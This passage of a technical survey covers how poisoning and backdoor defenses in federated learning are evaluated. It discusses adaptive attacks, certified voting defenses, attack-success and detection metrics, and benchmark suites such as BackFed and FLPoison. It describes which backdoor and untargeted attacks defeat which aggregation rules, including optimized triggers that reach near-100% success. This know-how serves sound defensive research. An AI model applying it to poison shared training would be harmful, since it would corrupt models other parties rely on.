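Fenaux and colleagues' evaluation of the combined defense also has a weakness, because it reuses the attacks they built for the first stage. They argue that an attack that gets as far as possible from the honest updates is also the best one against fine-tuning, the second stage. But two backdoored updates at the same distance from the honest ones can differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows about this stage could simulate it and train the update to survive it. The combined defense still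 needs to be tested against an attack designed for it to meet the standard of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

An adaptive attack can prove that a defense has a weakness but not that it has none, because a failed attack shows only that a particular search didn't find one. The researchers who run the search usually also designed the defense and want it to hold. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed tests of this kind.

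An attack's failure is better evidence for a defense if researchers show that the attack can succeed under easier conditions. They can run it with the defense off, and then with one component of the defense removed at a time. If the attack succeeds against a weakened version, as it did against the FLTrust variant, the search works and the missing component matters. If it fails against every version, the search is probably too weak. The attack should also do at least as well with more malicious clients or a looser threshold, apart from noise between runs.

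An adaptive attack's result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for it. A plot of damage against the number of search steps shows whether the attack was still improving when they stopped. Several different searches are better than one long one because they can get stuck in different places. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other optimization methods when gradients are unreliable, and they describe their unsuccessful ideas as well as the final attack. Publishing such a record with the code lets others continue from where the first search ended.

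When a federated defense is tested against several attacks, the worst complete training run is a fairer measure than the worst result for each input. A federated attacker has to commit to one attack during training, which produces one model for all inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests counting the most damaging attack for each image, but in federated learning this would combine results from separate training runs, which no actual attacker could do.

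### What certificates add

A certified defense uses a proof, instead of a search for attacks, to show that no attack by up to $m$ malicious clients can change the model's prediction on a given input. This guarantee is stronger than the usual theory for robust aggregation, which limits the change in the model's parameters but not the loss of accuracy, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues point out. FLTrust's guarantee, for example, holds for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

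The clearest example is the ensemble method that Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2021. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the server trains a separate model for every possible group of $k$ clients, and the models vote on each input. A malicious client can affect only the groups it belongs to. With $N$ clients, the share of groups without any malicious client is

$$c = \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

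If all the other groups change their votes, the winner loses at most a share $1-c$ and the runner-up gains at most the same. The answer is therefore safe if the winner's lead is more than $2(1-c)$. With 100 clients, this gives the following limits:

| Clients per model ($k$) | Malicious clients tolerated, unanimous vote | Malicious clients tolerated, 80% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 34 |
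| 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 |

Small groups tolerate more malicious clients, but each model then learns from less data and is less accurate. When clients hold very different data, a model trained on one client's data may never have seen some of the classes. Training a model for every group is also impractical, because 100 clients can form about 17 trillion different groups of 10. The server therefore trains on a random sample of groups, and the certificate holds only with a chosen probability.

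FLCert, from 2022, also uses votes. In one version, the groups of clients don't overlap, so each malicious client can corrupt only one group's vote. If all 20 groups agree on an answer, ten malicious clients could produce a tie, so the certificate covers up to nine. CRFL defends against backdoors. During training, the server limits the size of the model's parameters and adds random noise to them. Noisy copies of the final model then vote on the answer. The guarantee applies only while the attacker's changes stay below a certain size. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but reduces accuracy.

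Certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test inputs that the defense both classifies correctly and certifies against $m$ malicious clients. It relates to experimental results as follows:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under the worst attack} \le \text{accuracy under the tested attack}$$

If a defense has a certified accuracy of 60% and keeps 85% under the best known attack, its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. A better proof could raise the lower figure, and a better attack could reduce the upper one. Ranking a defense with a certified 60% below one that keeps 85% under a known attack would therefore be a mistake. A certified accuracy of zero shows only that the proof guarantees no accuracy, and the defense may still do well in practice.

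The guarantee also applies only to the inputs that the researchers certify. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images does not limit a backdoor's ASR, because the trigger changes the image. To limit the ASR, the researchers would have to certify images that contain the trigger and repeat the calculation for each new trigger.

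## Metrics and reporting

In a simulated attack, training produces a new global model every round, and researchers can score each one on thousands of test inputs. Published tables reduce these scores to a few numbers, so a defense's apparent success depends partly on which numbers the researchers chose.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the number of correct answers on ordinary test inputs divided by the number of inputs. Tests of untargeted attacks usually report how far it drops, which requires a baseline. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy with the plain mean and no attacker, $A_d$ the accuracy with the defense and no attacker, and $A_d^*$ the accuracy with the defense under attack. Then

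$$A_0 - A_d^* = (A_0 - A_d) + (A_d - A_d^*)$$

The first bracket is the drop in performance caused by the defense, and the second is the drop caused by the attack. A paper that reports only the second omits a drop that operators would face even without an attack.

*BackFed* trained FEMNIST models from scratch without an attacker, which shows how much accuracy each aggregation rule loses when there is no attack. The table also gives the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed-patch backdoor and the time the server takes to combine one round of updates. Robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the server's step for parameters where too few clients agree on the direction.

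| Rule | Accuracy, no attacker | ASR under attack | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 74.8% | 65.2% | 0.35 |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 66.9% | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 85.6% | 0.36 |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Median | 54.1% | 26.4% | 0.33 |
| RLR | 27.9% | 0.2% | 0.37 |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 98.3% | 0.58 |

Krum and RLR have the same ASR, but Krum lowers accuracy by about 7 points and RLR by 47. A model that has barely learned its task may not have learned the backdoor either, so a low ASR means little unless accuracy is also reported. The ASR and accuracy columns come from different runs, however. The attacks started from an already trained model, which was probably more accurate than one trained with RLR from scratch.

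### Attack success rate

Let $D$ be the test inputs that do not belong to the attacker's target class, and $x^{\text{trig}}$ the input $x$ with the trigger added. For a model $f$ and target answer $y^*$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D : f(x^{\text{trig}}) = y^*\}|}{|D|}$$

If $D$ also included the target class, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on ten equal classes.

Even with the right $D$, an unpoisoned model rarely has an ASR of zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes and an optimized trigger can fool it without any poisoning. In *BackFed*, the IBA attack, which trains a network to generate its trigger, reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. No aggregation rule can prevent that part of the ASR, so a fair test also measures the same trigger's ASR on an unpoisoned model.

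Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* that clean accuracy is no substitute for attack success rate (ASR). They simulated four operators training a shared model on jet-engine sensor readings. The model predicts how many operating cycles an engine has left and flags engines within 30 cycles of failure. One malicious operator altered 30% of its training examples by setting a temperature reading in the last cycle unusually low and labeling the engine healthy.

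When updates were combined with a plain mean, the model classified 94.9% of readings from failing engines as healthy if they carried the trigger. Its performance on unaltered data stayed within the normal variation between runs. A cruder attacker, who multiplied its update by −10, raised the typical error in predicted remaining life from about 18 cycles to about 84, which any operator would notice. Krum cut the backdoor's attack success rate by about a factor of ten. Separate output layers for each operator gave no protection alone, but combining them with Krum lowered the rate to 2.8% and slightly reduced accuracy.

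### Detection scores

Some defenses label each client or update as malicious or honest. Let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of malicious and honest updates that the defense flags, and $FN$ and $TN$ the numbers of malicious and honest updates that it does not flag.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Khan and colleagues report the false negative rate for FLDetector, which is one minus the recall. They measure the false positive rate during training under attack, whereas *BackFed* measures it only in rounds without attackers, and precision and recall only in rounds with them. A detector that removes few honest clients until an attack starts, and then removes half of them, would therefore have a much lower false positive rate under *BackFed*'s definition.

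Precision also depends on how common attackers are. If a share $q$ of updates is malicious, a detector with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ has precision

$$\frac{qR}{qR+(1-q)F}$$

With a recall of $R = 90\%$ and a false positive rate of $F = 5\%$, precision is 82% when 20% of updates are malicious, 15% when 1% are, and 2% when 0.1% are. Precision measured with 20% malicious clients is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a large federation where very few clients are malicious.

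Comparing a detector's precision with that of random flagging shows whether it does better than chance. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests, rounds that include malicious clients have an average of 1.5 among ten clients, so random flagging would have a precision of about 15%. Against the fixed-patch backdoor, FLAME had a precision of 4.1% and a recall of 11.5%. At those rates, it would have removed about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, raising the malicious share of the remaining clients from 15% to about 23%. The attack success rate was 84.2% with FLAME and 58.2% with the plain mean.

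High recall does not guarantee safety either. BackdoorIndicator, a detector that plants a test task in the model and checks how client updates affect it, caught 99.3% of malicious updates in the IBA attack. Its precision was 13.5%, so it flagged nearly every client, and the attack success rate was still 100%. FLDetector had a precision of 40% and a recall of 20% on all five attacks. Because the attacks are so different, the identical figures suggest that the type of attack did not affect which clients it flagged.

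### Time and communication

If training takes $T$ rounds with $n$ clients each, and the model has $d$ parameters of $b$ bytes, sending every client the model and receiving its update requires about

$$2\,T\,n\,d\,b \text{ bytes}$$

ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 model in *BackFed*, has about 11 million parameters of 4 bytes each, so a round with ten clients transfers roughly 0.9 GB, counting downloads and uploads. Most robust rules leave the traffic per round unchanged, but a rule that needs twice as many rounds to reach the same accuracy doubles the total traffic. Researchers should therefore report the rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy, along with any extra computation on the clients and storage on the server.

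The times in the first table differ by only a quarter of a second, but they come from a small network and 30 clients per round. Krum and FoolsGold compare every pair of updates, or 435 pairs for 30 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. Timing a rule with several different numbers of clients shows how its running time grows.

Running times are also hard to compare without knowing how the runs shared a machine. Mitra and colleagues report 5 to 8 seconds per round, but they also report that 24 experiments of 50 rounds each took about 41 minutes in total, or about 2 seconds per round. Both figures can be right if several experiments ran at once.

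### Average and worst case over several attacks

Wang and colleagues tested seven aggregation rules against six attacks on MNIST, with 6 of 20 clients malicious and a heterogeneity of $\rho = 0.6$. One of the rules was RFA, which uses the geometric median. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy with RFA |
|---|---|
| Label flipping | 96.70% |
| Gaussian noise | 96.25% |
| Mimic | 93.03% |
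| Inner product manipulation | 90.91% |
| ALIE | 90.67% |
| Bit-flipping | 9.15% |

The defense works well against five of the six attacks but fails completely against bit-flipping, where the model does no better than guessing among ten digits. The mean accuracy across all six is 79.45%, which makes the defense look moderately good. That mean is the expected accuracy if an attacker picks one of the six at random, but an attacker who knows the defense would choose bit-flipping every time.

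The mean also depends on which attacks the researchers include. RFA would average 93.5% without bit-flipping. If the researchers kept bit-flipping and added four more weak attacks that each left accuracy at 95%, RFA would average 85.7%, while its worst case would stay at 9.15%.

The ranking of rules changes too. The next table compares five of the seven rules in the same setting. The last rule in the table is the paper's own proposal and uses a truncated-quadratic loss that ignores distant updates.

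| Rule | Mean over six attacks | Worst case | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | 79.5% | 9.2% | Bit-flipping |
| Trimmed mean | 79.8% | 33.6% | Bit-flipping |
| Median | 82.8% | 52.8% | Inner product manipulation |
| Krum | 76.0% | 10.4% | Bit-flipping |
| Truncated quadratic | 95.0% | 92.5% | ALIE |

RFA and the trimmed mean are almost tied on average but 24 points apart in the worst case. The median is most vulnerable to a different attack than they are, so testing only one of these attacks would have given a misleading ranking.

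A worst-case figure rests on a single entry, which may be noisy. The median's 52.8% had a spread of 34 points between runs, while RFA's 9.15% had a standard deviation of only 0.38 points.

Readers should also recompute worst cases from the individual results. In the paper's three main tables, 6 of the 56 printed worst cases are higher than the lowest accuracy in the same row. The largest gap is for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients, where the printed worst case is 62.0% but accuracy under inner product manipulation is 46.8%. Five of the six errors overstate the worst-case accuracy of competing rules, so they don't exaggerate the advantage of the paper's own rule.

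### Measures over time

A backdoor's ASR can swing widely from round to round, because honest updates erase the backdoor and malicious ones restore it. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the ASR of the final round with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $W$, the last 10% of rounds:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}\text{ASR}_t \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t\in W}(\text{ASR}_t-\mu)^2}$$

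They call $\sigma$ a variance, although it is a standard deviation. Their printed formula also sums one more round than it divides by, so with 100 rounds, a constant ASR of 100% would give a mean of 110%. For untargeted attacks, they apply the same two measures to the accuracy lost in each round, relative to a model trained without an attacker.

Suppose training lasts 100 rounds and the attack success rate (ASR) in the last ten is 90, 85, 10, 88, 92, 80, 15, 90, 86 and 4%. A paper that reports only the final round would give 4%, and the defense would appear successful. The mean over the ten rounds is 64%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Reporting the mean alone would also be misleading, because a steady ASR of 64% would give the same value. Here the ASR was at least 80% in seven rounds and at most 15% in the other three, so an operator who deployed the model from one of these rounds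 at random would have a seven-in-ten chance of releasing a strong backdoor.

Clean accuracy should be reported in the same way as attack success rate (ASR), and for the same rounds. Chen and colleagues found that the distributed backdoor attack reached a high mean ASR on shopping records at one share of malicious clients, but clean accuracy collapsed at that share, so the operator would probably have discarded the model.

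*BackFed* reports three measures for each backdoor. The tail mean averages the ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the peak is the highest ASR in any round. Lifespan counts the rounds after the attack stops in which the ASR stays above 50%. These are the results for the fixed-patch backdoor on CIFAR-10:

| Rule | Tail mean | Peak | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 rounds |
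| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 rounds |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 rounds |
| RLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 rounds |

The plain mean and the median have nearly the same tail mean, but the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under the plain mean and 6 under the median. RLR has by far the lowest tail mean, yet its attack success rate (ASR) reached 100% at some point and stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attackers had stopped. Most of this would not show up in a test that ended when the attack did.

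Because ASR is noisy, its peak tends to rise with the number of rounds measured. If ASR varied independently from round to round around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the peak over 300 rounds would typically be about 14 points above that average. Lifespan depends on the 50% threshold, so a backdoor that settles at 49% has a lifespan of zero. Since *BackFed* trained for only 300 rounds after each attack, a lifespan of 299 in its tables means the backdoor outlasted the experiment.

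Reporting only the best round can also hide variation. Mitra and colleagues choose the round with the best prediction score on the test data, and argue that this is fair because they do it for every method. But picking the best round helps a method more when its results fluctuate more, so the choice can still affect a comparison. Choosing the round on separate validation data would remove the advantage of picking a lucky test result.

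### Unequal harm to clients and classes

Overall accuracy counts every test input equally, so clients with more test data influence it more. Suppose one client has 800 test images and 80% accuracy, and four others have 50 images each and 40% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 72%, but the average over clients is 48%, and four of the five clients are far below the overall figure.

Khan and colleagues found a milder version of this on FEMNIST. With the trimmed mean and no attacker, the model's overall accuracy was 82%, and individual clients' accuracies were close to that. The Fang attack lowered overall accuracy to 66%, with most clients below 66%.

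In one study, repairing the attacked model with FedRecover raised overall accuracy from 66% to 74%. But when the detector missed half of the malicious clients and wrongly removed half of the honest ones, every client's accuracy ended up below 66%. The study presents these results as curves of sorted client accuracies. Also reporting the lowest client accuracy and the 10th percentile would make such results easier to compare between papers.

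Accuracy can also fall more in some classes than in others. Khan and colleagues kept all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in class 0 but only 500 in each of the other nine classes. They trained with the trimmed mean, with and without the Fang attack, and compared overall accuracy with the mean of the ten per-class accuracies.

| Measure | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attack | Imbalanced, no attack | Imbalanced, attack |
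|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Mean per-class accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

The attacked model's overall accuracy was higher on imbalanced data than on balanced data (48% against 43%), but its mean per-class accuracy was much lower (27% against 43%). The difference arises because the model remained fairly accurate on class 0, which dominated the overall figure.

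The paper describes the imbalance only for the training images, but overall and mean per-class accuracy can differ only if the test set is imbalanced too. A test set with ten times as many images of class 0 as of each other class would fit the results without an attack, and come within about 3 points of the overall accuracy under attack. On that test set, a program that always answered "class 0" would have an overall accuracy of 53%, higher than the attacked model's 48%, but a mean per-class accuracy of 10%.

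### Repeated runs and error bars

Two runs of the same experiment differ because the software randomly draws starting parameters, batches and client selections. A seed fixes these draws, and repeating an experiment with several seeds shows how much the result depends on them. The survey by Khan and colleagues did not record how many papers do this. Mitra and colleagues checked nine earlier studies on aircraft engines, machine fleets and industrial devices, and found none that reported results from at least three seeds along with their spread. Nine studies from one area can't show how common this is in poisoning research overall, but the main tables in *BackFed* and in Khan and colleagues also give single values without error bars.

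The spread across runs is often small when a defense clearly works or clearly fails, and very large in between. Krum's accuracy under bit-flipping was 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 48.6 points, in the tests by Wang and colleagues with $\rho = 0.5$ and seven of 20 clients malicious. Three runs at about 94%, 94% and 10% would produce these numbers. If that is what happened, the mean describes none of the runs, and a paper with a single run would have reported either near-perfect robustness or total failure. Listing every run, or stating how many failed, is more informative here than a mean with an error bar.

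Mitra and colleagues used the same five seeds for every combination of attack and aggregation rule, and published the result of each run. This is better than most of the work they reviewed, but five runs still support only limited conclusions. Their 95% confidence intervals use a normal approximation, the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. The usual correction for estimating $s$ from only five runs replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which makes the interval about 40% wider.

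Their significance test has a more serious limit. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs, and described clean accuracy under the backdoor as statistically unchanged. With five pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if accuracy drops in all five runs. Mitra and colleagues warn that the test has low power and that a high p-value doesn't prove equality. Better evidence for a hidden backdoor is that clean accuracy changed by no more than the variation between seeds while the ASR was 94.9%.

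The spread across seeds also reflects only the factors that the seeds change. In the main engine experiments, the same operator was malicious in every single-attacker run, so the spread doesn't show whether the attack would work as well from another operator's data. In a simulation with unequal clients, the seed should also change which clients are malicious and, if the data is split artificially, how it is divided. Using the same seeds with and without the defense then matches the runs, so differences between federations don't obscure the defense's effect.

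## Shared benchmark suites

To compare a new defense with ten older ones, a researcher needs working code for all eleven defenses, the attacks, the data splitting and the training. When teams write this code separately, their versions differ in small, unintended ways. A benchmark suite is a public package that supplies this code, so the researcher only has to add the new defense.

Six suites cover poisoning in federated learning. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) covers untargeted attacks. It was built at Uppsala University, the University of Hong Kong and the Research Institutes of Sweden, and published at a conference in 2024. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) adds attacks and defenses to FedML, an existing library for federated training. FLPoison (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three other Chinese universities. ByzFL, also from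 2025, is a Python library by research groups at EPFL in Switzerland and INRIA in France, who explain its use in *ByzFL Documentation*. *BackFed* covers only backdoors. TFLlib (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also simulates slow devices and lost connections.

| Suite | Attacks | Defenses | Data | Clients | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blades | 6 untargeted | 6 | UCI-HAR, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 60 (30 for UCI-HAR), all in every round | 0–40% |
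| FedSecurity | 6 poisoning, 3 that reconstruct private data | 17 | Loaded through FedML | Set by the user | 1 client in the sample file |
| FLPoison | 8 model poisoning, 7 data poisoning or hybrid | 17 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 50 or 20, all in every round | 48% or 20% |
| ByzFL | Several, such as sign flipping | Several, which users can chain | MNIST in the worked example | 4 in the worked example | 1 in the worked example |
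| *BackFed* | 5 backdoors, 3 ways to strengthen them | 13 | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, text | 100 on CIFAR-10, 10 per round | 10% |
| TFLlib | Backdoor and untargeted | None in the main tests | Images, text, shopping and hospital records | 100, 10 per round | 1–10% |

Most of the models are small. Blades uses small convolutional networks and a ten-layer ResNet. FLPoison uses ResNet-18 and LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network. FedSecurity has the widest range, from logistic regression to large language models. Han and colleagues also ran one FedSecurity experiment on real devices instead of simulated clients.

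### Specifying an experiment

In Blades, the researcher describes an experiment in a short text file. The sample file that Li and colleagues print marks some entries for a grid search, in which the software runs every combination of the listed values:

- 0 or 5 malicious clients
- the mean or the median as the aggregation rule
- label flipping, or inner product manipulation at a strength of 0.1 or 100

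This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 runs. Six have no malicious clients, so the choice of attack doesn't affect them. They are two baselines, each run three times.

The number of runs grows quickly as a benchmark covers more settings. For example, testing every combination of four clipping thresholds, three learning rates, six attacks and five seeds takes 360 runs for one defense on one dataset.

FedSecurity also uses a text file, with one block for the attack and one for the defense. In the sample for Multi-Krum, the defense block includes the number of malicious clients. Anyone who copies the sample therefore gives the defense a number that a real server wouldn't know.

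A ByzFL experiment is a short Python program. The documentation's example has three honest clients and one malicious one, with MNIST divided among the honest clients by a Dirichlet partition at α = 0.5. The attacker uses inner product manipulation with strength 3. The server clips each gradient to a maximum length of 2, applies nearest-neighbor mixing, and then takes a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end. Accuracy rises from 6.0% to 97.3% over 1,000 training steps, but it falls from 93.2% to 85.9% between two checks along the way, so the stopping point affects the result here too. The example shows that ByzFL can apply several defenses in sequence, but it doesn't show which of the three stopped the attack.

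In a smaller example from the same documentation, three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for the first parameter, and a malicious client sends −4, the negative of their mean. The trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and returns 2.5, while the honest clients' mean is 4.

ByzFL also has a module that automates tests of aggregation rules against attacks across many configurations. The researcher still has to decide which result to use when choosing a setting. Choosing a clipping threshold by its accuracy under the same attacks that appear in the final table overstates how well the defense works, whether the tuning is automated or manual.

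### Adding a defense

FedSecurity divides the server's work into three stages, and a defense can act in any of them. Before aggregation, it can change or remove client models. During aggregation, it can replace the average with another rule. After aggregation, it can alter the new global model, for instance by adding noise.

Norm clipping, for example, belongs in the first stage. A researcher who wanted to add it would:

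1. Write a function that receives the client models and the previous global model.
2. Subtract the global model from each client model to get the client's update.
3. Shorten every update longer than the threshold $M$, and add the global model back.
4. Return the changed list, which the suite then averages as usual.
5. Enter the defense's name and the value of $M$ in the experiment's text file.

The attacks, data and training code stay the same. A defense like FLAME would need two stages, since it discards and clips models before aggregation and adds noise afterward. A defense that uses past updates, like FoolsGold, needs to store them. FedSecurity creates its defense object once and keeps it for the whole experiment, so the object can hold those updates.

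FedSecurity runs model-poisoning attacks on the server just before the defense, where the attack code can access every client's model. Blades also lets an attack read the honest updates at the end of each round. This is convenient for programmers, but it gives the attacker full knowledge by default, so an experimenter who wants to simulate an attacker that sees only its own clients has to write that restriction into the attack.

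The code for an attack also shows how strong it is. In their sample code for ALIE, Li and colleagues shift every parameter by one standard deviation, whereas the common formula gives a shift of only about 0.26 standard deviations for 60 clients, 12 of them malicious.

### Untargeted attacks in Blades

Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials, training with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds or with FedAvg for 400 rounds of 20 local steps. They had every client take part in every round, because a random selection might contain a malicious majority, which robust rules can't handle. Full participation therefore excludes one of the main risks a cross-device server faces.

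Three of the six defenses are older rules: the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The other three combine several steps. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes those farthest along it. SignGuard compares updates by how many of their values are positive or negative, and ClippedClustering clips updates and then clusters them. These three generally withstood the attacks better than the older rules.

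The choice of training algorithm changed which attacks were dangerous. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, sign flipping did little harm to any defense, even with 30% malicious clients. With FedAvg, it defeated four of the six with only 15%. ALIE and Min-Max did much more damage under FedSGD than under FedAvg. (FLPoison's averages show the reverse for sign flipping.)

Sign flipping probably became stronger because a malicious client in Blades reverses its gradient during local training. Under FedAvg, the client takes 20 of these reversed steps before sending its update, each starting from the worse model that the previous step produced.

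Testing a defense in a single setting can hide its weaknesses, as happened with DnC. The paper that introduced DnC reported robustness with up to 20% malicious clients under FedSGD. Under FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST, Blades found that sign flipping by three of the 60 clients (5%) was enough to defeat it.

With only 10% of clients sending random noise, four of the six defenses failed on Fashion-MNIST. Li and colleagues found that the honest clients' gradients had grown out of control. With 20% malicious clients, they reduced the problem by limiting the length of gradients during training or by adding batch normalization, a standard layer that keeps a network's internal values in range. Final accuracy alone would not have shown that the failures came partly from unstable training rather than entirely from the aggregation rules.

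They also tested two common additions to training:

- **Momentum.** A client that sends a running average of its recent gradients made every rule more robust to ALIE on CIFAR-10. Momentum on the server helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.
- **Privacy noise.** Some systems add random noise to updates to protect clients' data. With light noise (a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 100$), accuracy on Fashion-MNIST hardly changed. With heavy noise ($\varepsilon = 1$) and 10% of clients running ALIE, the models did little better than guessing.

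The second result matters for deployment, because an operator who wants both privacy and robustness can't add up the results of separate tests.

### FLPoison's 2,040 settings

Zhang and colleagues crossed 15 attacks with 17 defenses, two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity:

$$15 \times 17 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2{,}040$$

The data is either IID or split by a Dirichlet partition at α = 0.5. The algorithms are FedSGD and FedOpt with five local passes. FedOpt's server learning rate is 1 and all clients are weighted equally, so it works like FedAvg with equal weights. All clients take part in every round. On MNIST, 24 of 50 clients appear to have been malicious, and on CIFAR-10, 4 of 20.

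The table shows averages for the plain mean and seven defenses. The accuracy columns cover the eight model-poisoning attacks, and the ASR columns cover the seven attacks that poison data.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
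| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

FLTrust has the highest accuracy on both datasets, but no defense is best in all four columns. Of the 17 defenses, Multi-Krum is the best against data poisoning on CIFAR-10, but it does worse than the plain mean against model poisoning on MNIST.

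#### Why so many rules lost to the plain mean

Six of the 17 defenses had lower average accuracy on MNIST than the plain mean, largely because 24 of the 50 clients were malicious. Krum and Multi-Krum require $2f+2<n$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients and $n$ is the total. This condition fails here because both sides equal 50. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, would need at least 99 clients. A trimmed mean that drops the 24 highest and 24 lowest values averages only the remaining two.

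The suite's settings are even less suitable for bucketing, because they fall outside its stated limits on both datasets. If the server shuffles 50 such clients into buckets of two, only about 27% of the buckets contain no attacker. On CIFAR-10, the 4 attackers among 20 clients can corrupt four of the ten buckets, and Krum needs at least eleven buckets to tolerate four bad ones. Bucketing's low averages in the suite are therefore little evidence of how well it works within its limits.

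FLTrust doesn't depend on an honest majority, so it has a built-in advantage when 48% of clients are malicious. It also received a clean root dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data. A separate test on MNIST, with 10%, 20% and 48% malicious clients, supports this reading. From 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. On CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious clients, FLTrust led DnC by about two points.

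#### What the averages contain

FLPoison's average accuracies on MNIST appear to include runs without any attack. Averaging its results over attacks and then defenses should give the same number as averaging in the other order. For FedSGD with IID data, the average across the defense table is 77.9%. The average across the attack table is also 77.9% if the no-attack column is included with the eight attacks, but 75.5% if it isn't.

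Including an attack-free run raises the average scores of weak aggregation rules most. If the plain mean reaches about 95% without an attack, excluding that run lowers its average from 62.4% to about 58% over the eight attacks. FLTrust's average would fall by less than one point.

The grid also lacks averages for FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and for DeepSight under data poisoning on CIFAR-10, because runs ended in errors that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the defenses' fixed settings. These gaps affect 88 of the 2,040 experimental settings. A defense that crashes under its published settings has a practical problem, but the missing results don't show whether it would have worked with other settings.

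#### Other results

Non-IID data hurt every defense under model poisoning. FLTrust did best, averaging roughly 80%, while the next group, including DnC and norm clipping, averaged about 66%.

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were designed for untargeted attacks, but they were also among the best defenses against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues ranked defenses against data poisoning by adding the share of clean accuracy that survived to the share of triggers that failed, for a maximum score of about 2. Only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75.

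The defenses' running times varied widely. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain mean, which requires very little computation. FoolsGold took about 1,600 times as long as the mean, and DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long, partly because DeepSight runs up to 20,000 random inputs through the clients' models.

### Optimized triggers in *BackFed*

In A3FL and IBA, the attacker keeps improving the trigger during training. The July 2025 version of the suite tests both attacks against 13 defenses on CIFAR-10 and against seven of those on FEMNIST. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack for those seven and the plain mean. RFA is the geometric median, and RLR reverses the server's step where too few clients agree.

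| Rule | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | IBA, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, FEMNIST | IBA, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 96.9% | 100.0% | 60.1% | 97.6% |
| Median | 98.9% | 100.0% | 53.7% | 99.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| RFA | 99.4% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 31.9% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 100.0% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Norm clipping | 90.0% | 100.0% | 64.7% | 98.0% |
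| RLR | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

The other six defenses are designed to detect malicious updates, and IBA had a 100% success rate against all of them on CIFAR-10. Of the 13 defenses, only RLR kept the rate below 100%, and IBA still succeeded on most images against it. Part of this success doesn't come from poisoning, since IBA's trigger caused an unpoisoned model to misclassify images up to 60% of the time.

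A3FL reached at least 90% against nine of the 13 defenses. Its lowest figure was 17.2%, against BackdoorIndicator, but this detector flagged nearly every client in rounds with attackers, so the model hardly changed in those rounds. RLR's low figures also came with a large loss of accuracy.

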